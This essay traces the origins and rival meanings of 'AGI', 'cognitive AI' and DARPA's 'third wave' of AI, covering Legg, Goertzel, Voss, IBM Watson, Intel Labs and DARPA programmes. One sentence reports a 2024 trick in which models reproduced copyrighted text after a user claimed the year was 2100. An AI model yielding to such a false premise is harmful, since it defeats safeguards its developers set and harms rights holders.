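# Cognitive AI, third-wave AI and artificial general intelligence: what the labels claim and who uses them

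## Where the terms came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad abilities at or near the human level. People who use the term disagree about how broad and how near human level those abilities must be, and how to test for them. The IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024; last revised July 2026) finds no academic consensus on what would qualify. Other labels partly overlap with AGI. Companies use "cognitive AI" for systems designed around functions of the human mind, but their criteria vary. "Third-wave AI" comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and refers to AI that adapts to context and explains itself.

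These differences in definition affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that some people expect AGI in three years and others in fifteen or twenty, and that when he talks to them, he often finds they define it differently than he does. Sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen and disagrees only about what to call AGI.

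### Some basic vocabulary

A narrow AI system does one task or a small set of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. Today's chatbots and agents run on such models. This task seems as specific as chess, but Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

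Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks are exams written for people, such as the SAT or the bar exam. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that a machine that scores well on such an exam may still be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

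"Strong AI" has two meanings. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in 2005 for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, and contrasted it with narrow AI. The term "human-level AI" compares a machine with people and leaves open whether the machine has a mind. The timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes both men and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 to measure human-level AI by an "employment test", the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

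### Who coined "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about the arms race that might follow if factories could copy themselves. Gubrud argued that people limit the scale of industrial production and military operations because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars", and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

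Gubrud's definition follows from that worry. He meant systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

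The researchers who later spread the term had not read the paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but thought it better than the other suggestions, and Springer published the book under that title in 2005.

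Goertzel rejected "Strong AI" because it implied that everybody else's AI was weak, which seemed insulting, and because Searle had already given the phrase another meaning. In a 2020 interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he also objected to "Real AI" because the narrow work he was doing himself, on genomics data among other things, was real too. Another contributor, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence", but the group disliked how the initials might sound in the United States.

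Goertzel didn't think much of the three words he ended up with either. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he hoped to build more than tools. No real system is totally general. Legg and a colleague had collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence". Goertzel did like the term's obvious link to "AI" and its echo of the "g factor", the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. That echo is also a drawback, since some cognitive scientists deny that any such single ability exists.

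Accounts differ on who coined the phrase. Legg remembers proposing it to Goertzel, and the notes to DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022) call Legg "the man who coined the phrase". Peter Voss, who also wrote for the book and now runs the AI company Aigo.ai, says he helped coin it. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly and gives the year as 2002, while The Atlas Society's biography *Peter Voss* gives 2001. By 2020 Goertzel was no longer sure whether Legg or Voss had suggested it in a private email discussion, and said that perhaps both believed they had invented it.

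The emails were private, so the answer depends on what people remember. Of the dated accounts among these, Goertzel's from 2011 is the earliest. He names only Legg, and Legg's own recollection agrees. Voss said on a podcast by the chipmaker Intel that the three of them tried different ideas and "decided on" the title, which could still be true if one of them thought of it. Legg probably proposed the words, and Voss probably helped choose them. Nobody disputes that Gubrud used the term first, and Goertzel and Legg both say they learned of his 1997 paper only years later.

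### Why researchers wanted another word

By the late 1990s, most people who said they worked on AI worked on particular problems. Voss and Jovanović describe this as a shift of intelligence from the machine to its engineers. The engineers of a chess program work out how a computer could play chess, and the program carries out their solution. Voss and his colleagues wanted the machine itself to work things out, so that it could learn a new job without its makers solving it first. They saw this as the field's original aim. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", did describe machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

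Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, people considered anyone who even mentioned building thinking machines "a nutcase". The new term gave researchers with that ambition a common name to organize under, and Mitchell describes it as an attempt to get the field back to its original goal.

Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it sorted colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those with frivolous aims. Some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the phrase "artificial intelligence" never referred to one coherent set of technologies. The Dartmouth proposal grouped programming languages, neural networks,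 computational complexity and other topics under a heading that might appeal to a funder. Bender is right about this grouping, but the proposal also contained the ambition that the AGI researchers claimed to revive, so their history is selective rather than false.

Legg also said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he had meant "AGI" as the name of a field of study, which explains much of the later trouble with the term. A field's name doesn't need a precise definition, and biology has no agreed definition of life. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine. "And then it needs a definition," Legg said, adding that perhaps he should have supplied one.

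### Five choices in any definition

Anyone defining such a machine must settle five things: how wide a range of tasks counts, how well the machine must do them, which people to compare it with, who judges it, and what the judge looks at. A pocket calculator and an early chatbot, such as one built on the first large language models, show why these are separate decisions.

Musser contrasts a calculator with a chatbot to show that generality and level of intelligence are independent. The calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any human being, but it does nothing else. The chatbot could attempt a recipe, a poem or a point of law, but did most of them badly. A definition based on level alone would rank the calculator above the chatbot, and one based on breadth alone would do the reverse. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google comes close to defining AGI by breadth alone when he argues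 that it arrived as soon as machines had language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Someone who reserves the term for machines that also do those things well can accept all his facts and still disagree that AGI has arrived.

Definitions in use differ on both points. Bergmann and Downie write of matching or exceeding people "across any task". The AI evaluation organisation METR, in *AGI* (2025), requires automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, which "any task" includes. According to Mitchell, common definitions stopped covering the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. Legg sets a lower level than METR for "minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically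 do. He reserves "full AGI" for a machine that covers the whole range of human thought, up to creating new theories in physics and great symphonies.

Mathematics does not get around the choice of breadth. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ runs over all computable environments, V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count more than complicated ones. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and the theory leaves the choice of computer open. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that this free parameter changes the weight of every task, and that K cannot be computed anyway. A definition meant to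 cover every possible task therefore still needed a decision about which tasks matter, and Legg now takes human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural reference point.

"Human level" can be measured only once a definition specifies which humans it means and what tools they have. Alan Turing specified the humans in 1947, when he said that a planned machine could do any job of a "human computer", which at the time meant a clerk who did sums. A pocket calculator easily outperforms such a clerk working with pencil and paper, but it has no advantage over a clerk who also has a calculator. Similarly, how a chatbot compares with a lawyer may depend on whether the lawyer is a novice or a specialist, and on whether the lawyer is allowed to search the case law or use a chatbot too.

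The judge may look at results alone, as Gubrud and Nilsson proposed. Searle's strong AI is a claim about what goes on inside the system. A third option is to look at how efficiently the system learns. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. The calculator scores zero on this measure because it never learns. The chatbot does not obviously do well either, because it needed an enormous amount of text to reach its modest level. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar complaint about the models of 2026, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to learn from the whole Internet.

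METR notes that some people define AGI by its effect on the economy, for example world growth of 10%. Legg has a good counterexample to one measure of this kind, the proposal that an AGI should be able to turn $100,000 into a million. A trading algorithm might do that and be unable to do anything else. Conversely, a machine with the abilities of a typical person would meet Legg's own standard for AGI, but he does not think it would necessarily revolutionise the world.

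Definitions of AGI rarely say who decides whether a system qualifies. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI specified no definition, test or threshold when they said in September 2026 that AGI was here. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which someone would have to measure. The choice of judge also matters outside the laboratory. Mitchell warns that where government policies refer to AGI, different definitions could change how those policies apply.

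### Tests and lasting disputes

An operational definition, which states a concept as a test that a system can pass or fail, can settle all five choices at once. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued for such definitions in 1927, saying that we know what we mean by length when we can say how to measure it. Fortune (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests AI agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, as part of a wider effort to replace vague definitions of AGI with something closer to measurement.

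Legg's proposal is one example of such a test. Examiners assemble a large suite of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how people typically perform. A system that falls short of that performance on any task fails. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and they may examine its internal workings. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

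The test includes the search because, as Legg told Patel, no list of what people can do will ever be complete. But the search reintroduces judgement, since someone has to pick the team, decide how long it may look, and rule on whether a task it finds is one that people can typically do. A pass would also convince only those who accept the test. Chollet, for example, holds that skill at particular tasks is a poor proxy for intelligence, so he could remain unconvinced by a system that passed Legg's suite.

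The philosopher W. B. Gallie described disputes of this kind in 1956. He called a concept "essentially contested" when people keep arguing about its proper use, each side has reasonable grounds, and no further fact or dictionary would end the argument. Democracy and art were among his examples. Such words name a valued achievement with several parts, which people rank differently. Two citizens may both admire democracy while one cares most about elections and the other about equality.

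AGI fits this description fairly well. It names a prized achievement with several parts, and researchers rank breadth, skill and speed of learning differently. But not every dispute about AGI is of Gallie's kind. When Legg finds that he and another forecaster expect the same events and differ only over the word, their disagreement ends once each says what he means by it. Chollet's disagreement with people who measure task performance would continue even after both sides defined their terms, because it is about what intelligence is. People who disagree this deeply can still bet on a date if they first agree on a test and on who will apply it.

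## DARPA's third wave of AI

DARPA sorts AI into three waves. In the first, experts write rules by hand ("handcrafted knowledge"). In the second, systems learn statistical patterns from data ("statistical learning"). The third, "contextual adaptation", was still to come when DARPA named it. Arati Prabhakar presented the scheme in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director. John Launchbury, who ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, explained it at length in 2017 in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He offered it as a level-headed alternative to talk of machines that might displace humanity. Neither he nor Prabhakar required a third-wave system to match a human being.

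### Three waves and four abilities

The scheme rates each wave on four abilities. Prabhakar's slides describe perceiving as taking in "rich, complex and subtle information", learning as something done "within an environment", abstracting as creating new meanings, and reasoning as planning and deciding.

Launchbury's example of the first wave is TurboTax, a program for filling in tax returns. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, which the program applies to a person's wage statement. It reasons well about the facts it receives, but it perceives almost nothing else and can't learn or abstract. Launchbury thought first-wave methods were still useful, since they had just done well in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest to find flaws in software automatically.

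First-wave systems do badly in the natural world. In 2004 DARPA challenged teams to build a car that could drive itself across about 150 miles of desert. No car got further than eight miles, because the vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape ahead was a rock or a shadow. Five cars finished a year later, after the teams had begun to use machine learning and to treat sensor readings as probabilities.

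In Launchbury's geometric explanation of the second wave, each photograph is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and the photographs of one face form a clump tangled up with the clumps for other faces. Each layer of a neural network stretches and squashes the space a little, until the last layer has separated the clumps. Training starts with random calculations, then repeatedly compares the network's answer with the right one and adjusts the calculations slightly, 50,000 or 100,000 times. The resulting system perceives and learns well, but Launchbury credits it with very little ability to reason and no new ability to carry knowledge from one domain to another.

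He called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", a description no person would have given. Another recognised a panda, but after an engineer added a distortion invisible to people, it was 99% certain that the animal was a gibbon. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after 24 hours because Twitter users sent it offensive messages and it began to produce its own.

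Launchbury gave two more examples of what he wanted from the third wave. Asked why a picture shows a cat, a third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur, whereas a second-wave system could report only that "cat" had the highest probability. In the second example, a system has models of how a hand moves when it writes a four or a nine. It can compare a new character with each model, so it might need only one or two examples where a second-wave system needs 50,000. Launchbury expected third-wave systems to learn the structure of such models over time, then use them to perceive and reason. He said more tentatively that the models might also support abstraction.

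### What AI Next paid for

In September 2018 DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced the "AI Next" campaign, a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion. The announcement, DARPA (2018), listed four weaknesses of second-wave systems: they depend on large amounts of good training data, do not adapt to changing conditions, offer limited performance guarantees and cannot explain their results.

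The money was for "new and existing programs", and the announcement does not give the share that was new. Not all of it was for the third wave. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page, which the agency now marks as complete, lists five areas of work. One is the next generation of algorithms, aimed at explanation and common sense. The other four mostly involve using machine learning more widely, making it more robust, protecting it from deception and running it on less power and data. One planned use was vetting people for security clearances within a week.

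DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019) reports that Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, said two of the campaign's three thrusts concerned second-wave systems, which still lacked robust underpinnings. "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies," he said. That is a sensible way for a military agency to spend money, but "$2 billion for third-wave AI" is the wrong description of it. DARPA used the label as a single heading for more than 20 programmes meant to advance AI and more than 60 that applied it.

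### Learning joined with logic

DARPA took up the third-wave idea more directly in Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Neuro-symbolic systems combine the first two waves by joining neural networks to explicit rules and logic. In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) said it wanted both because machine learning is opaque and fragile and needs too much data and computing, while symbolic systems can come with assurances but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. DARPA's *ANSR* page attributes several faults of machine learning to its inability to use context and background knowledge.

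A system for searching by drone, built by a funded team at Monash University in Australia, shows how this can work. In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square with no-fly zones. Neural networks spot the cars, using code that a language model writes. A world model then combines the sightings over time and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A symbolic planner chooses where to fly next.

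The full system found 61.8% of the targets. A baseline that paired a standard object detector with a standard route planner found 29.6%. Replacing only the planner raised this to 31.7%, replacing only the vision system raised it to 36.2%, and replacing both without adding the world model raised it to 40.3%. The remaining 21.5 points came from adding the world model's background knowledge, which supports DARPA's hypothesis. But the researchers gave the world model an accurate map of the walls, trees and roads at the start, which a drone over an unfamiliar town would not have.

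DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) describes a plan for ANSR to end with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise, a much harder test than a simulation. The programme was small. Budget figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* total about $47 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2026.

Alvaro Velasquez, who managed ANSR in 2023, later made a wider case for the approach with Bhatt and other colleagues in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (2025), which collects results from across the field. In one, a system with the laws of physics built in predicted the motion of an off-road vehicle as well as the best existing method, with 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. In another, a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter reasoning component beat GPT-4 by over 30% when people judged its text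 for quality and for how well it followed logical constraints. Both tasks suit the method because someone can write down the physics or the constraints beforehand. The results are weaker evidence about open-ended work, where nobody knows the rules in advance. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

### DARPA's criteria and a 2026 language model

Language models are second-wave systems in how they are built, because they learn statistical patterns from text. Forecast International classed them as second-wave in July 2025 and wrote that the third wave had yet to arrive fully. But DARPA also described the waves by what their systems can do, and today's models are much harder to classify by that standard.

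Current models clearly meet one of the criteria on Prabhakar's slides, natural communication between people and machines. They also reason, at least as DARPA defined the word, "to plan and to decide". They write working software and mathematical proofs, which takes more than the "minimal reasoning ability" ascribed to the second wave on the slides. Velasquez and colleagues cite research concluding that large models rely on statistical patterns and lack true reasoning, but that objection concerns how the models reach their answers, which DARPA's definition does not restrict.

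Whether models can learn from one or two examples is less clear. A model shown two invoices rewritten in a company's unusual format will usually rewrite a third correctly, but only after its developers have trained it on an enormous amount of text. Matt Turek, deputy director of Launchbury's old office, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that the best systems train on essentially all the data on the internet. A model therefore meets this criterion only if the count of examples excludes its training data. Launchbury's handwriting example has the same ambiguity, since the system needs few examples only because it already has a model of how hands move.

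Models partly meet the demand that a system learn as it encounters new tasks. They adapt well within a session, and the best now do well on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments. They usually lose what they learned when the session ends, unless the product saves notes or the developer retrains the model. Developers have some reason to prefer this, as Tay showed. DARPA still sees gaps in military surveillance, where the relevant information changes from mission to mission. An undated DARPA page on that work describes large vision-language models as weak when the evidence is spread over space and time, as with a crowd that disperses unusually fast.

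Any current chatbot passes Launchbury's cat test because it will mention the ears, paws and fur, but those features may not be why it answered "cat". Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek for CSIS, said that a model's explanation often bears no resemblance to the actual cause of its answer. Turek agreed that the problem was hard and added that people also make up explanations after the fact. Models do not meet the higher standard in Prabhakar's slides, which is that a user should know when the system will succeed and when it will fail.

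Models trained on examples also lack strong performance guarantees, because training puts no firm limit on the errors they can make with a new input. DARPA's ANSR page notes that retraining, the usual fix, may not remove a defect. Allen gave an example from 2024 in which some models refused to reproduce copyrighted text until the user said that the year was 2100 and the copyright had expired.

The remaining two criteria are too vague to apply. The first is that a system should construct "explanatory models" of real-world phenomena. Turek described the argument that a network must build a model of the world to predict text well, but he treated it as a hypothesis and doubted that it would lead all the way to human-level intelligence. DARPA's scheme includes no test for whether a network contains such a model. The second is abstraction, which Prabhakar defined as creating new meanings and Launchbury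 as applying knowledge from one level or domain in another. A language model can explain a contract by analogy with football, but its training text covers so many subjects that it is hard to say which transfers are new.

Even the classification by method has blurred. Launchbury expected the third wave to come from combining the first two, and a chatbot that writes a program and runs it to check a sum arguably does this already. DARPA's list of weaknesses was still a good guide to what would stay difficult about guarantees and honest explanations, but a poor guide to how far statistical learning could go in reasoning and adapting to new tasks.

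### Other third waves

Aigo and Intel have both said they are building third-wave AI in DARPA's sense. Others use the term "third wave" but define the waves differently.

*Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) uses "third wave" to mean a technical approach. A neural network learns from data, researchers extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, and a logical system reasons with that description. The results then constrain further learning. In one method the paper discusses, a logical rule becomes part of the error score that training reduces. If the rule is that every cat is an animal, the score rises when the network rates a picture as more likely to show a cat than an animal.

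This is close to what DARPA funded under ANSR, but a system could meet DARPA's criteria without any explicit logic, and including logic wouldn't guarantee that it adapts well. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) also puts the first wave in the 1980s and the start of the second in the 2010s, whereas DARPA's 2018 announcement has them starting in the 1960s and the 1990s. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb acknowledged that their field still needed standard benchmarks, so it had no agreed way to show that the third wave had arrived.

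Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also described a third wave of AI in 2023, but he meant a new way of using AI. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which The Independent quotes, he said the first wave was classification and the second was generation, meaning systems that produce new text or images. The third would be "the interactive phase". In a passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2023), he said people would give an AI a general goal and it would use tools, other people and other AIs to reach it. He said this was the plan for Pi, his own company's chatbot. His first two waves both fall within DARPA's second, and his count omits hand-written rules, which were DARPA's first.

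A year later, Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, said that its new Agentforce software "represents the Third Wave of AI" (Salesforce, 2024). The press release contrasted Agentforce's agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers' questions, with "now-outdated copilots and chatbots". As evidence, it cited the publisher Wiley, which reported resolving over 40% more cases than with its old chatbot. That may matter a good deal to a customer, but it doesn't test any of DARPA's four abilities. According to VentureBeat, Salesforce's first two waves were predictive models and generative AI, and Benioff foresaw a fourth wave of "droids" and placed AGI in a "mythical fifth wave".

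## Cognitive computing and cognitive AI at IBM, Intel Labs and Aigo

IBM, Intel Labs and the start-up Aigo have all described their systems as "cognitive". IBM mostly used the word to sell products, and Intel Labs used it for a research programme. Aigo's founder, Peter Voss, uses it for what he considers the only workable way to build AGI.

### IBM after Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For each clue, Watson searched a stored library of text for possible answers and scored each one by more than a hundred methods. Machine learning then combined these scores into a confidence estimate, and Watson pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough. This worked very well for trivia, though Watson occasionally made odd mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" to a clue about U.S. cities.

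IBM began to call such technology "cognitive computing", and in 2014 it set up a Watson division with a planned investment of $1 billion. In the white paper *Computing, cognition and the future of knowing* (2015), John Kelly, who oversaw IBM's research, defined cognitive systems as those that "learn at scale, reason with purpose and interact with humans naturally" without being explicitly programmed for each task. He presented them as a third era of computing, after tabulating machines and programmable computers.

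Kelly also distinguished cognitive computing from AI's older ambition to imitate people. He wanted to measure success by practical results, such as returns on investment or diseases cured, rather than by the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. IBM wrote in its 2017 principles for the technology that its purpose was to augment human intelligence and that such systems would not realistically become conscious or independent. Cognitive computing was therefore a much more modest aim than AGI. It was also very hard to fail at, because Kelly gave no threshold for learning, reasoning or natural interaction, and even an email spam filter learns at scale.

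IBM sold a wide range of products under the name. Watson for Oncology suggested cancer treatments, based on training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Other Watson services helped companies build chatbots or search their documents. From 2016 IBM also reported results for a business segment called Cognitive Solutions, which had revenue of about $18 billion that year. The segment included transaction-processing software that banks and airlines had been running on IBM mainframes for decades and that had little to do with Kelly's definition.

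Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had spent much of his career trying to get computers to understand stories, accused IBM of fraud in an essay titled *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*. He criticized a 2015 television advertisement in which Watson's voice tells Bob Dylan that it has read all his lyrics and that their main themes are that time passes and love fades. Schank objected that anyone who lived through the 1960s knew Dylan for protest songs. A program that works from the words alone can miss this because the songs seldom name what they are protesting against. In Schank's view, Watson processed words without understanding them, and calling it "cognitive" led the public to think it understood.

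IBM defended the label by saying its systems were meant to augment people's abilities. Kelly's white paper and the 2017 principles described tools that help people decide, and neither promised a machine that understands things as a person does. This is a fair answer to critics of the white paper, but it does little to answer Schank, who was attacking an advertisement in which Watson chats about what songs mean. Far more people saw the advertisements than the white paper.

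The medical work damaged Watson's reputation further. University of Texas auditors reported in 2017 that the MD Anderson cancer centre had spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business. IBM also phased out the "cognitive" label. It renamed its Cognitive Solutions segment "Cloud & Cognitive Software" in 2019 and later dropped "Cognitive" altogether. Its 2023 platform, watsonx, keeps Watson's name, but IBM sells it as AI. The company doesn't claim to have reached AGI, which Bergmann and Downie call "a hypothetical stage in the development of machine learning".

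### Intel Labs and iFlytek

Intel Labs had a more ambitious goal than IBM. On an undated page about its research, Intel said it expected cognitive AI systems to emerge by 2025. These systems would understand language, use common sense, reason and adapt to new circumstances. Intel was looking for principles that would lead to "human-level cognitive abilities".

In *Beyond Input-Output Reasoning* (2022), Gadi Singer, who directed the work, listed four properties that AI systems lacked. A five-year-old who has just learned to dress herself, for example, will notice the white tag at the back of her father's neck and tell him his shirt is inside out. An AI system of 2022 would not have done so unless taught to, and it would not have known why he might want to hear it.

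A *world model* lets a system simulate possible outcomes before it acts. Suppose three forklifts share a warehouse and each has ten possible next moves, which makes 1,000 combinations. A fourth raises the number to 10,000. Singer argued that a network which maps inputs straight to outputs has to cover all these paths, which soon becomes unmanageable. A system with a separate model of each forklift can add a fourth by copying one, then simulate only the relevant futures.

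*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what another person believes or wants. Singer gives the example of a considerate person who doesn't mention the cookies in the break room to a colleague on a diet. At the time, developers often trained social chatbots to keep conversations going for as many turns as possible. Singer thought this trained the chatbots to hold people's attention but did not train them to model people's minds.

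*Continual learning* means learning from experience after deployment. If a hospital's system reads on Monday that a new drug causes rashes, it should take this into account on Tuesday without its developers having to retrain it.

*Late-binding context* means using the most recent relevant information when answering a question or making a decision. In programming, "late binding" means leaving a choice open until the program runs. If someone asks how to get to work, an assistant with this property would check whether the trains are on strike that morning and whether the person owns a car.

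Current chatbots do best on late-binding context, since they can search the web and read a user's files before answering. Their design partly resembles Intel's proposed architecture, "Three Levels of Knowledge", which combined knowledge available instantly, knowledge on standby and knowledge retrieved from outside. They mostly lack continual learning. The other two properties are harder to judge, because Singer asked for more than the right behaviour. A chatbot that knows about the diet will usually leave out the cookies, but Singer wanted an explicit, structured model of the other person that a system could reason about logically. He gave no test for whether a system has such a model.

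Intel roughly predicted what machines would be able to do by the middle of the decade, but it was mostly wrong about the method. It thought that ever-larger models trained on all digitised data could not scale at a reasonable cost, and that neural networks would have to be combined with explicit knowledge bases. Instead, most of the gains in language and reasoning came from larger models, which companies kept building at enormous cost. Singer also wrote that the AI of 2022 "cannot even come up with a simple plan", which is no longer true.

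The Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek uses "cognitive" for a stage of AI. It says machines first learned to calculate, then to perceive speech and images, and are now learning to understand and reason. When iFlytek launched its Spark chatbot in May 2023, it called the large language model behind the chatbot a "cognitive large model". Voss, by contrast, says large language models are not cognitive AI.

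### Why Voss thinks language models cannot become AGI

In 2023 Voss and Jovanović thought it unlikely that purely statistical methods would lead to AGI. Voss has since said that they "cannot", though he admits that this depends on how AGI is defined. In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, he says that an AGI must learn "incrementally, in real time, by itself". It should come to do all the mental work of a capable person dependably, and that work includes making discoveries. He has three main objections to language models: they do not learn in real time, form proper concepts, or monitor their own thinking.

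In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, Voss objects to how models learn. Developers, he explains, collect all the data beforehand and run a huge number of calculations that gradually reduce the model's errors. The result is "frozen, read-only AI". A child who sees one picture of a giraffe can recognise the next giraffe, and Voss expects the same of a truly intelligent machine.

Voss thinks none of the workarounds developers use solves the problem. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can make the model worse at things it already does well. A company can connect the model to a database of company documents, but this doesn't change the model's own knowledge. The context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, can hold a long conversation, but the model may fail to identify which earlier remarks still matter.

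"Frozen" is a fair description of most language models in use, but Voss goes too far in saying that the way a model is trained makes it impossible to update in real time. An engineer can run one training step on one new example. The difficulty is doing this repeatedly without damaging the model's older knowledge or letting users teach it nonsense. People are working on this. The start-up Noeri, quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, agrees that most AI "is trained once and then frozen" and says that its own research has shown the benefits of learning after deployment. Voss told Intel's podcast InTechnology that he would change his mind about the path to AGI if someone could train a model in bulk and then update it in real time.

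Some prominent people in mainstream AI also think continual learning is essential. According to *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters at GPT-5's launch that AGI would come when AIs could learn continuously. Singularity University reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers such learning critical and expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, has long said that language models will not produce human-level AI. Sutskever and LeCun have both started companies to try other approaches. Their views support Voss's account of the problem but don't show whether Aigo has solved it.

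ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, partly tests how much a frozen model can do without this ability. In September 2026, the AGI Society reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. So a frozen model can work out an unfamiliar environment about as well as people can, provided it keeps its earlier reasoning. But each of these environments is small, whereas a new employee goes on learning for months, and saved reasoning may be a poor substitute for that.

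Voss's second objection is that statistics produce the wrong kind of concept. He told InTechnology that in word2vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers, "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because texts mention dogs and cats together so often. People would consider a dog and a puppy more alike.

Voss's example is weak. In the word2vec vectors that Google released in 2013, "puppy" is slightly closer to "dog" than "cat" is, although some other sets of word vectors do place "cat" closer, as Voss describes. Word2vec also gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model recalculates the numbers for every sentence, so "bank" has different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". A current chatbot can explain that a puppy is a young dog and a cat is another species. Voss could reply with the better argument that it learned this from text, without any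 experience of dogs, but that applies less to models that also train on images and video.

The third objection is that language models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Voss once helped develop a test of thinking skills in South Africa that was meant to avoid cultural bias. He says the work taught him that metacognition is the best predictor of general intelligence. People who did well automatically picked a mental technique that suited the problem. He compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking that can correct quick intuitions, which he says language models lack.

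This objection has weakened the most over time. Current reasoning models have some metacognition. They work through a problem in steps, notice some of their own mistakes and try another approach. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which would be hard to do without catching errors. But this metacognition is patchy, and models are still bad at recognizing when they don't know something. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also point to persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models.

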